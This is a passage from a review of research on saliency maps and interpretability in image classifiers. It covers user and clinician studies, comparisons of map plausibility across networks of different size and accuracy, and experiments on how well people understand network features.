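| Choose a chess move | Which pieces matter | One method helped, two did harm |
| Predict confusions between look-alike classes | Little, because the same parts matter for both | No benefit or harm |
| Check the label of an everyday object | Little they can't see already | No benefit |
| Estimate someone's age | Where the wrinkles are, but not how many years they add | No benefit |

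The evidence is strongest for detecting biases. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues (2020 and 2022), people decided whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. With maps, they were more likely to recommend a classifier that worked normally and less likely to recommend a biased one, though they did not fully reject it. Maps did not help them with faults that have no particular location, such as wrong training labels or network weights reset to random values. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and judge the classifier by its predicted labels.

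Developers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a map that does reveal a bias. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can explainability methods be used to support bug identification in computer vision models?*, found that some developers stopped searching once a few examples had suggested a plausible problem. Some also assumed that the features highlighted in correctly classified images must be the relevant ones. This assumption is unsafe because a model can classify an image correctly using an irrelevant feature, as the wolf classifier could by relying only on snow.

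The chess study by Puri and colleagues (2019) shows that some maps don't help even when the task is suitable. Experienced players solved chess problems better with one attribution method, but worse with two others that highlighted too few or too many positions on the board.

This explanation may be circular. Müller derived the factors from the studies after seeing their results, and acknowledges that inferences about what a task requires can be wrong. Knowing that a map helped with a task makes it easy to conclude that the map suited the task. One group of tasks also seems to contradict the explanation. These tasks asked people to work out which parts of an image influence a classifier's performance, which is almost exactly what maps show, but the results ranged from benefits to harm. A stricter test would have researchers classify new tasks before anyone runs the experiments.

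### Teaching categories and diagnosing retinas

In image tasks, maps seem to help people most when used as teaching material. In *Teaching categories to human learners with visual explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught people to distinguish similar butterflies, eye diseases and Chinese characters, using feedback that included a map highlighting the relevant parts of the image. According to Müller, people trained with maps were more accurate in a later test, and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) found the same for similar bird species.

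Teaching differs from checking labels in two ways that may explain the benefit. Learners know that the feedback shows the right category, so the map does not push them towards a wrong answer. They can also compare highlighted parts across many images and work out a rule, much as Chu and colleagues' participants benefited from general advice on where to look in a face. But the teaching programs also chose which images to show, so their success cannot be credited to the maps alone.

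*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradients explanation* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps with doctors who examined photographs for retinal damage caused by diabetes. Müller reports that the maps made doctors more accurate for patients with this damage, but only when the classifier was right. For patients without it, the maps led doctors to diagnose it anyway, possibly because maps often highlight something even in a healthy image.

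Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how many of the patients have the disease. Suppose maps help doctors recognise 5 more of every 100 diseased retinas but lead them to misdiagnose 2 more of every 100 healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom 500 have the disease, the maps lead to 25 more correct diagnoses and 10 more false alarms. If only 100 have the disease, they lead to 5 more correct diagnoses and 18 more false alarms. The maps could still be worthwhile in the second case, because a missed disease may do more harm than a false alarm. But a result from a specialist clinic may not apply to mass screening, where fewer patients have the disease.

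### Weak comparisons and missing tests

Some of the reported benefits rest on very easy comparisons. In *HIVE* and the food and animal experiment, people did better with maps than by guessing or with random pixels, but this doesn't show that they would do worse without a map. Even so, in every study that compared performance with guessing, Müller found at least one condition in which people using maps did no better than chance.

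People with maps usually did no better than the classifier alone, a more demanding standard of comparison. When they did do better, people with no maps or meaningless maps often beat the classifier by a similar amount, so the maps could not explain the gain in those cases.

Only 52.9% of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. In the others, readers cannot tell whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce. About half of the publications included the user study mainly to evaluate a new technique, which gives researchers a reason to choose tasks that suit it. This may partly explain why standard maps did worse than extended maps or other kinds of explanation in 19 of 25 comparisons.

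At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, and only six (8.8%) used experts in the subject of the images. Only one of those six, *Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024), examined whether the level of expertise matters. It had radiologists look for bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones, while the less experienced did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps whose colour showed whether the classifier had found a fracture. It therefore seems unlikely that one display is best for all doctors.

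### Clinicians since the review

Research with clinicians has grown quickly since Müller's search. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025, 23 of them in 2025. The studies involved 861 clinicians, with a median of ten per study. Thirty-seven studies used attribution methods. The researchers judged only eight of the 51 studies to have a low risk of bias.

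Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved diagnoses or other decisions in 23 of 34. The second figure overstates their benefit, because in some of the 23 studies the gain attributed to explanations came from the classifier's prediction. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was not significant, and 31% of the decisions that people changed because of the maps became worse.

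Other well-controlled studies in the review had similar results. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when coloured maps accompanied the predictions. Adding maps of the tumour's location to a confidence score lowered the accuracy of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. Forty-five emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when a hospital gave them predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during routine work.

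Better attribution methods might not solve the problem. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main analysis because its heatmaps were designed by hand. These heatmaps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and attribution errors cannot explain that result because no attribution method was used.

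### Studies that found a benefit

The most substantial recent benefit comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images, first with only the classifier's diagnosis and then again with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

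The improvement is roughly half an image out of 16. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may come from looking at each image twice. A control group that saw the plain predictions twice would have shown how much.

The explanations also differed from ordinary saliency maps. Chanda and colleagues had trained the classifier on dermatologists' annotations, and it named a diagnostic feature as well as marking its location. The result fits the idea that people need to know both where the evidence is and what it is. Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar contrast in prostate scans. Ten radiologists did not detect lesions more accurately with attribution maps, but in another study, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with interactive explanations based on medical concepts. The two studies used different designs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

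For retinal screening, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) tested a version of BagNet, the patch-based network from *HIVE*. Six ophthalmologists graded images under three conditions: without help, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with up to 12 boxes around the most important patches. The paper reports faster and more accurate screening, but the group was small and three of the six were co-authors.

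The highest reported accuracy also comes from a small group. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 lung images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. They too saw every image a second time, which could have made them faster and more accurate. A bright patch over a possible tumour also shows that the classifier flagged something suspicious, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

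Evidence from pathologists is even less specific to maps. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue with and without AI assistance. They diagnosed high-grade precancerous changes and invasive cancer more accurately with assistance, but some also followed the AI when it was wrong and missed invasive cancers they had diagnosed correctly without it. The experiment compared assistance with no assistance, so it does not show whether maps would have prevented or encouraged these errors.

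### Why a map may not reveal an error

A saliency map can warn a radiologist of an error only if maps for wrong predictions look different from maps for right ones. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this without human readers. The researchers trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated both on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

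The researchers measured a map's plausibility by how concentrated it was on the chest. If 80% of the map's total value lies in a chest region that covers half of the image, the score is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A map spread evenly over the whole image scores 1. They then calculated how often a randomly picked correct finding would score higher than a randomly picked wrong one. The result would be 50% if the score were useless for telling them apart.

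At the original hospital, the figure for the maps was 48% with the convolutional network and 52% with the transformer, compared with 65% and 66% for the networks' own confidence. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps reached 62%, but its confidence was still more informative, at 69%. Combining map scores with confidence improved error detection by at most about one percentage point at any site.

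The relationship also changed between hospitals. Among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Hanoi. A rule learned at the original hospital for using the maps therefore made error detection worse in Hanoi.

Chapagai and colleagues point to a reason such maps may add so little. Networks like their DenseNet-121 average each channel of the last layer, then take a weighted sum of those averages to get the class score. A class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, shows the same weighted values at each location in the image. It therefore shows where the score comes from but gives no independent evidence of whether the score is right.

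A radiologist may notice signs of error, such as a highlight on the wrong part of a lung, that a measure of how concentrated a heatmap is on the chest would miss. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heatmaps 45.8% of the time and fully agreed only 22.2% of the time, so experts do not automatically accept what a map highlights. But disagreeing with a map helps a patient only if the classifier is more likely to be wrong when the expert disagrees.

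## Whether larger and more accurate classifiers highlight the regions people mark

Tests of attribution methods usually compare them on the same classifier. Studies of whether better classifiers give better maps compare classifiers instead, and they mostly score the maps by their overlap with regions that people have marked. This overlap measures plausibility, not how well people perform a task with the map, and in at least one experiment it did not predict how well people understood a network's features. It can still test one assumption behind the use of benchmark accuracy, that the maps of more accurate networks highlight the objects.

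### Eleven networks and three sets of images

Cedro and Chlebus used photographs of cats and dogs and two sets of chest X-rays, one for COVID-19 and one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest). Each of the three datasets had two classes and came with masks showing where the animal or disease was.

Of the 11 networks, four ResNets (18 to 101 layers) and three DenseNets (121 to 201 layers) were trained from scratch on each task. The other four had already been trained on other images: a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on about 224,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and two vision transformers on more than 14 million photographs. The networks ranged in size from 6.9 million to 302.8 million adjustable weights.

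The researchers trained each network three times from different random starting values and scored 200 test images each time. They computed maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and feature permutation. GradientSHAP averages gradients over several random baselines. Feature permutation swaps small square patches between images and records how much the network's performance changes.

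Their main score is Relevance Rank Accuracy, here called rank accuracy. If the mask $GT$ covers $K$ pixels, and $P_K$ is the set of the map's $K$ highest-scoring pixels, then

$$\mathrm{RRA}=\frac{|P_K\cap GT|}{K}.$$

Suppose a cat covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image. If 8 of the map's top 20 pixels lie on the cat, the rank accuracy is 0.4.

The other score, Dual-Polarity Precision, also uses the sign of the attributions. It averages the share of positive attribution that lies inside the mask and the share of negative attribution that lies outside it.

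### The score of a random map

A map that ranked pixels at random would not have a rank accuracy of zero. In an image of $N$ pixels, each of the top $K$ pixels would have a probability of $K/N$ of landing inside the mask, so the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot K\cdot\frac{K}{N}=\frac{K}{N}.$$

The chance level is therefore the mask's share of the image, or 0.2 for the cat in the example. On average, the masks cover 1.4% of the image for pneumothorax, 18.1% for COVID-19 and 29.7% for the pets. If the scored images have masks of typical size, the chance levels are about 0.014, 0.18 and 0.30. The next table compares these levels with the lowest and highest scores among the 11 networks for each method.

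| Images | Chance | Feature permutation | Grad-CAM | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | .18 | .258–.377 | .195–.349 | .198–.233 | .201–.235 | .247–.296 |
| Pets | .30 | .293–.372 | .313–.458 | .325–.356 | .328–.358 | .320–.367 |
| Pneumothorax | .014 | .009–.022 | .009–.024 | .016–.031 | .018–.032 | .014–.033 |

Cedro and Chlebus report that scores were higher on the pet dataset than on the other two, but this is largely because pets fill more of the picture. With the three methods that score individual pixels, no network scored more than .07 above chance on the pet dataset.

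A fairer way to compare the scores is by how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score of 1 each one covers. The best pet score (.458) covers 23%, the best COVID-19 score (.377) covers 24%, and the best pneumothorax score covers only 2%.

A score above chance does not prove that a map responds to the individual image. Pets tend to be near the middle of a photograph and infections are in the lungs, so a map that highlighted the same area in every image would probably beat chance.

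Dual-Polarity Precision adds little information. When attributions can be negative, a random map has a share $m$ of its positive values inside a mask that covers a share $m$ of the image, and a share $1-m$ of its negative values outside it. These two shares average 0.5 whatever the size of the mask. The scores for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP were all between .495 and .504.

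Grad-CAM has no negative values, so half of its score is always zero. A random map with only positive values would score $m/2$, or about .15 on the pets. The two vision transformers scored .155 and .158, barely better than random on this measure, and the best network reached .225. Cedro and Chlebus give Grad-CAM's baseline as 0 and describe its scores on the pets as clearly higher.

### Larger networks did not have more plausible maps

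Cedro and Chlebus compared networks of different sizes within each family for every dataset, method and score, which gave 90 tests. After correction for multiple testing, 42 showed a significant difference, and the differences were mostly negligible to small. The largest network came first in only 11 of the 42, or about a quarter. Each family had two to four sizes, so if size were irrelevant, the largest network would come first in a quarter to a half of the tests.

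There were exceptions in both directions. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy on the COVID-19 images rose with DenseNet size, from .221 to .285 to .323. On the pneumothorax images, the plain gradient matched the masks best with the smallest ResNet.

The study is better evidence about size than about accuracy because the larger networks were hardly more accurate. Cedro and Chlebus measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the COVID-19 images, every network had an AUC of at least 0.98, so accuracy varied too little to show much about whether more accurate networks produce better saliency maps.

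On the pet images, the DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays reached an AUC of .85, while the same architecture trained from scratch reached .99. Yet their rank accuracies differed by less than .03 with every attribution method. The more accurate network scored slightly higher with four methods and slightly lower with feature permutation.

Pretraining gave no consistent advantage either. Of 60 tests, 30 showed a significant difference, with pretrained networks ahead in 15 and networks trained from scratch ahead or tied in the other 15. Fourteen of the 30 involve the CheXpert network on the two datasets where its training never stabilized, and Cedro and Chlebus advise against relying on those results. Excluding them leaves a split of eight to eight.

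The results were evenly split overall but differed between datasets. On the pet images, the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of dogs, produced more plausible maps in all four significant comparisons. On the pneumothorax images, the DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays produced less plausible maps in all four. Pretraining on similar images therefore does not guarantee more plausible maps.

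Pretraining did make ResNet-50's maps of the pets depend more on what the network had learned. Cedro and Chlebus reset the weights in ten randomly chosen layers and measured how much the maps changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no remaining correlation. Pretraining raised this score from .848 to .998 for plain gradient maps and from .593 to .904 for Grad-CAM.

### Detecting a collapsed lung without highlighting it

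The pneumothorax images are the clearest example of a classifier performing well while its maps miss the marked region. The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached an AUC of .87, matching the best network in the study. Its rank accuracy was between .016 and .019 with all five attribution methods, compared with .014 for a random map.

Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the marked area. One possibility is a chest drain, which doctors often insert to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A network that detects drains could do well on the test images but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

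The small masks may also lower the scores. At the networks' input size, the average mask covers 709 pixels, while each cell of Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid in a ResNet covers 1,024. So even if the right cell is the brightest, many of the top-scoring pixels can fall outside the mask.

This cannot explain the poor results of the methods that score single pixels. Their best rank accuracy was .033, which is more than twice the chance level but means that about 97% of the top-scoring pixels were outside the mask. Researchers could fill in the marked region, as in the mammogram study, to find out whether the attribution methods or the networks caused the poor results.

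### Seven methods compared with radiologists

Researchers who built a chest X-ray benchmark in 2022 used expert performance as an upper reference point for the maps' scores, alongside the lower one that chance provides. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to set the standard. Three others then outlined the findings independently, and the researchers compared their outlines and the maps from seven attribution methods with that standard.

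Even the second group of radiologists did not match the standard closely. Their highest average intersection over union for any finding was .72, for an enlarged heart. Experts often disagree about exactly where a finding ends, so nobody should expect a map to score close to 1.

Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 generally outperformed the other combinations of method and network. Its intersection over union was still 24% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its brightest point landed on the finding 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. On two findings that affect the lung tissue, Grad-CAM overlapped with the standard more than the radiologists did.

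High accuracy on a finding did not guarantee that the saliency map highlighted the right region. For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, the classifier had an AUC of .969, one of its highest, but the map's brightest point fell on a device only 35.5% of the time.

The classifier's confidence in an individual image was somewhat more informative, with a correlation of .285 with the overlap across all findings. Combining many trained networks also gave better overlap than using a single one for all ten findings. However, the researchers averaged the networks' maps as well as their predictions. Averaging removes noise, which could improve the overlap even if better classifiers don't have more plausible maps.

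### Accuracy on ImageNet and the regions people click

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared a broader group than chest X-ray classifiers. It covered 84 networks trained on ImageNet, from older convolutional networks to vision transformers.

The human maps came from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. In both, a player selected the regions of a photograph that mattered for recognising the object. These regions appeared on a blank canvas, and a partner tried to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner was another person in Clicktionary and a VGG16 network in ClickMe. The value of each pixel in a map is the probability that a player selected it. Clicktionary covers 200 photographs and ClickMe covers 196,499.

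Fel and colleagues computed a plain gradient map for each network and photograph and compared it with the human map using Spearman's ρ. People do not agree perfectly either: the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players was .66. The researchers therefore divided each network's average correlation by that figure:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\text{average }\rho\text{ between network and people}}{0.66}.$$

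A DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, at 38%, or a ρ of about .25. Among networks more accurate than this one, alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate network, ranked the correct class first for 85.8% of the photographs but had an alignment of only 22%. BagNet33 had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63%.

The researchers also tested a fixed map like the one that could beat chance in the pet photographs. They averaged all the ClickMe maps and compared the result, which was brightest near the centre, with the human map of each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this average map did, even though it contains no information about the individual photograph.

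In ClickMe, players may have learned to select regions that helped VGG16 rather than regions that would help a person. But Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Clicktionary, where the partner was human.

They also tested whether people and networks could use the marked regions equally well. They showed 199 crowd workers photographs with between 1% and 100% of the marked region visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. The networks classified the same images. BagNet33 most closely matched how people's accuracy rose as more of the region became visible, while more accurate networks tended to differ more from people. The regions came from Clicktionary, so the experiment does not test whether people benefit from a network's own saliency maps.

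Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the trade-off. The most accurate networks may use helpful information that people overlook, or they may have learned shortcuts that work on ImageNet but not elsewhere. Both explanations weaken the case for benchmark accuracy, because the extra accuracy would not come from the regions people consider relevant.

### Training networks with human maps

The trade-off is not inevitable. Fel and colleagues developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, that resembles CYBORG but compares a network's gradient maps with the ClickMe maps. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the quantity that training minimises is

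$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+-z(P_i(\phi))^+\big\rVert.$$

The first term measures classification errors. In the second, $g$ is the network's map and $\phi$ is the human one. $P_i$ shrinks both maps to several sizes, so that they have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ puts the maps on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only the regions of above-average importance. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

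With this method, a vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. When Fel and colleagues trained ResNet50 and VGG16 the same way without human maps, the models only matched their published accuracy, so the training schedule alone does not explain their accuracy gains.

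The method trains networks to produce the maps that the test scores, so the rise in alignment is less surprising than it looks. The animal experiment is more informative because the training did not target it. As more of the marked region became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer needed to see more of the region.

These results show that accuracy and plausibility can rise together if researchers train for both. But someone who knows only that one network is 4% more accurate than another can't tell whether the improvement came from training on human maps or from better use of the background.

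### Newer networks and other training goals

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison using a public library of networks from about a decade of progress, including vision transformers and networks pretrained on images and text from the internet. A ResNet50 with adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify adversarial images correctly, matched the ClickMe maps best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. Alignment dropped steeply among more accurate networks.

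Linsley and colleagues also looked for design choices that could explain the differences in alignment. Alignment was related to the training data and procedure among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. Their examples show ordinary transformers relying on backgrounds and watermarks.

Comparisons across a library of networks cannot isolate the cause, because the networks differ in design, size and data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept all three the same and changed only the training goal. They trained 11 versions of a network on a weighted mix of two goals, telling classes apart and learning which images are likely to occur, as an image generator does. The weight on the second goal rose from 0, where the network learned only to tell classes apart, to 1, where it learned only which images are likely.

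The maps matched the ClickMe maps best with a weight of 0.3 on the second goal. They were diffuse and fragmented with no weight on it, and lost their focus on the object with too much. A network's training goal can therefore change the plausibility of its maps even if its design and data stay the same. The best weight differed for other kinds of human likeness. For example, matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous images took a weight of about 0.8, so a network with the most plausible maps is not necessarily the most human-like in other ways.

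The three ClickMe papers agree, but they are not independent, because they share an author, Thomas Serre, and the same collection of human maps. The networks' maps in the first two papers were computed from gradients, and the networks might have ranked differently with another attribution method.

### The attribution method can reverse the ranking of networks

Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, tested two attribution methods on each of four networks of roughly comparable size and accuracy, two of them convolutional (ResNet-101 and EfficientNet B6) and two transformers (Swin and CaiT). The human masks came from Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark of 100 ImageNet photographs in 20 classes. The table shows the average intersection over union between the masks and the attribution maps.

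| Network | Type | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | .221 | .189 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | .197 | .216 |
| CaiT | Transformer | .082 | .101 |
| Swin | Transformer | .079 | .264 |

Of the four networks, Swin has the least plausible maps with XRAI and the most plausible with Grad-CAM. The correlation between the two rankings (ρ = −0.4) means little with so few networks, but Swin's score changes greatly between the two methods.

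According to the paper's abstract, convolutional networks match people better with XRAI and transformers match them better with Grad-CAM, but the claim about transformers is true only of Swin. CaiT scored lowest of the four models with Grad-CAM, and the transformers' average of .18 is slightly below the convolutional networks' .20. In the study by Cedro and Chlebus, the two vision transformers also had the lowest rank accuracy with Grad-CAM on the pet and COVID-19 images.

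Part of the difference may come from how researchers adapt Grad-CAM to transformers. Grad-CAM normally uses a network's last convolutional layer, which these transformers do not have, so researchers must choose another layer and sometimes rearrange its values into a grid. A poor choice of layer can therefore produce a low score even when the network uses the object. Morrison and colleagues limit their conclusion about the two methods to the layers they chose.

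The networks had similar accuracy, but their overlap scores with XRAI differed by a factor of almost three. Someone choosing between them could not have relied on accuracy, and could have used the overlap scores only if they planned to use the same attribution method.

### People preferred maps from less accurate networks

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, so it is a good test of whether people prefer maps from more accurate networks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports such a test, in which 65 graduate students with at least a year of computer vision experience rated plain gradient maps for ten small pictures of clothing from the FMNIST dataset and ten photographs from CIFAR-10.

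Each image came with maps from three networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a step that blurs the channels of an early layer to reduce noise. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They did not know which network had produced which map. They also compared the three maps side by side and picked the easiest to understand.

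| Training | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 under attack | Enough information | Trust | Picked as clearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 4.8% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 54.3% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 80.8% | 53.9% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students gave the lowest ratings to maps from the most accurate network and trusted its classifications least, although it made only about half as many errors on ordinary images as the other two. The other two networks resisted attacks far better, so trusting them more was justified in that respect. But a map of an ordinary image doesn't show how the network would respond to an attack.

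The students described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and the adversarially trained network's maps as sharper but incomplete. These comments are about how the maps look. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports much smaller differences in fidelity, measured with a score that tracks the effect of removing important pixels. The three networks' plain gradient maps scored .22, .21 and .23 for the clothing, and .20, .23 and .24 for CIFAR-10.

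The students did not have to predict what the networks would do or spot the networks' errors, so it is unknown whether the maps they preferred would have helped them do either. Even the highest-rated maps averaged only slightly above the middle of the scale.

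## Benchmark accuracy and people's understanding of a network's features

A few experiments measure how well people perform with explanations of networks that differ in accuracy. Each explanation covers a feature inside a network rather than the network's decision about one image. A feature is a pattern that part of the network responds to, such as wheels or striped fur. People study photographs that contain the pattern, sometimes with heatmaps, and then have to find it in a new photograph or describe it.

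Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the first large comparison in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The nine networks they compared included GoogLeNet (an early convolutional network with 6.8 million weights), several versions of ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and ConvNeXt-B (89 million weights). They studied 84 randomly chosen units from each network. In a convolutional network, a unit is one channel.

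In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Two new photographs, one of each kind, appeared between the two sets, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Random guessing would be correct half the time. At least 63 people per network completed 40 trials each.

People were right about 80% of the time with every network, although the networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. They did slightly worse with ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers than with GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were not significant. Larger networks were no easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

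In another condition, participants saw synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, instead of the example photographs. They did worse with these images, and their performance seemed to decline as the networks became more accurate.

The 80% also overstates how easy the units are to understand, because the two new photographs produced some of the most extreme activations in ImageNet. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with the example photographs and fell close to chance with the synthetic images.

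### Right answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can pass this test without understanding the unit. For example, if the weakly activating photographs show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other new photograph is probably the right answer, whatever the unit responds to.

To measure the effect, they repeated the test with uninformative examples, replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000). People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants), both significantly better than guessing.

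In the 2023 experiment, people were right 83% of the time with ResNet-50 and 80% with ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their ranking.

However, the reversal depends on how one makes the correction. ResNet-50's higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the room available gives

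$$\frac{83-60}{100-60}=0.58,\qquad \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6}=0.57,$$

which is practically a tie. The control experiment therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is. It also cannot show how often people use elimination when the examples are informative. They may rely on it less when they have something better to go on.

### A machine-run version for 835 networks

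In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced human participants with a program that measures how similar two photographs look. This let them score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower interpretability scores, with a correlation of about −0.5 to −0.6.

The score had a correlation of .98 with people's results on the nine original networks and predicted which previously untested units people would find easy or hard. It is therefore a good substitute for people in this test, but it may also have the problem of elimination.

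Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new photographs, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set of examples. With its terms rearranged, the quantity that determines the program's probability of being right is

$$\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)\big]+\big[s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how well the strongly activating examples identify the right photograph, and the second measures how well the weakly activating examples rule out the wrong one. If the strongly activating examples were uninformative, the first bracket would be about zero, but the second could still produce a right answer.

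Some of the negative correlation could therefore come from elimination being easier in less accurate networks. Researchers could test this without participants by recomputing the score with mid-ranked photographs as $E^+$, which Colin and colleagues used when testing people.

In the same paper, Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a single network, a ResNet-50, through 100 passes over its training data, so this result does not depend on comparing different designs. The score, again from the forced-choice format, rose to about .93 after the first pass, then fell as accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

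### Features that are spread over many units

A single unit may be the wrong thing to explain. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more patterns than it has units, so one unit can respond to several unrelated patterns. Explaining units one at a time would then make a network whose patterns are spread over many units look harder to understand than it is.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with ResNet50 and VGG16 in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They compared single units with concepts extracted by CRAFT, which finds recurring visual patterns. To make answering by elimination harder, they tried to choose weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, but only partly succeeded.

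| Network | ImageNet accuracy | People's accuracy, single units | People's accuracy, CRAFT concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76% | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 72% | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did about equally well with single units from both networks, but they did significantly better with CRAFT concepts from ResNet50, the more accurate network (z = 2.14, two-sided p ≈ .03). Two networks are too few to establish a general relationship between accuracy and people's performance, but the result shows that a difference between networks can appear with one type of feature and not another.

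For their 2026 comparison, Colin and colleagues used another way to separate overlapping patterns, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rewrite the activations of a larger one as a combination of a few features. In a vision transformer of size B, each image patch has a vector $e$ of 768 activations. The autoencoder converts it into 7,680 feature values $z_k$, keeps the 38 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then reconstructs the original vector from what remains:

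$$e\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and each $d_k$ is a direction that represents one feature. Because only 38 features can describe a patch, training tends to produce features that each capture a recurring pattern, but it does not guarantee that people will recognise the pattern.

### Pointing at a feature

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on images with class labels. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

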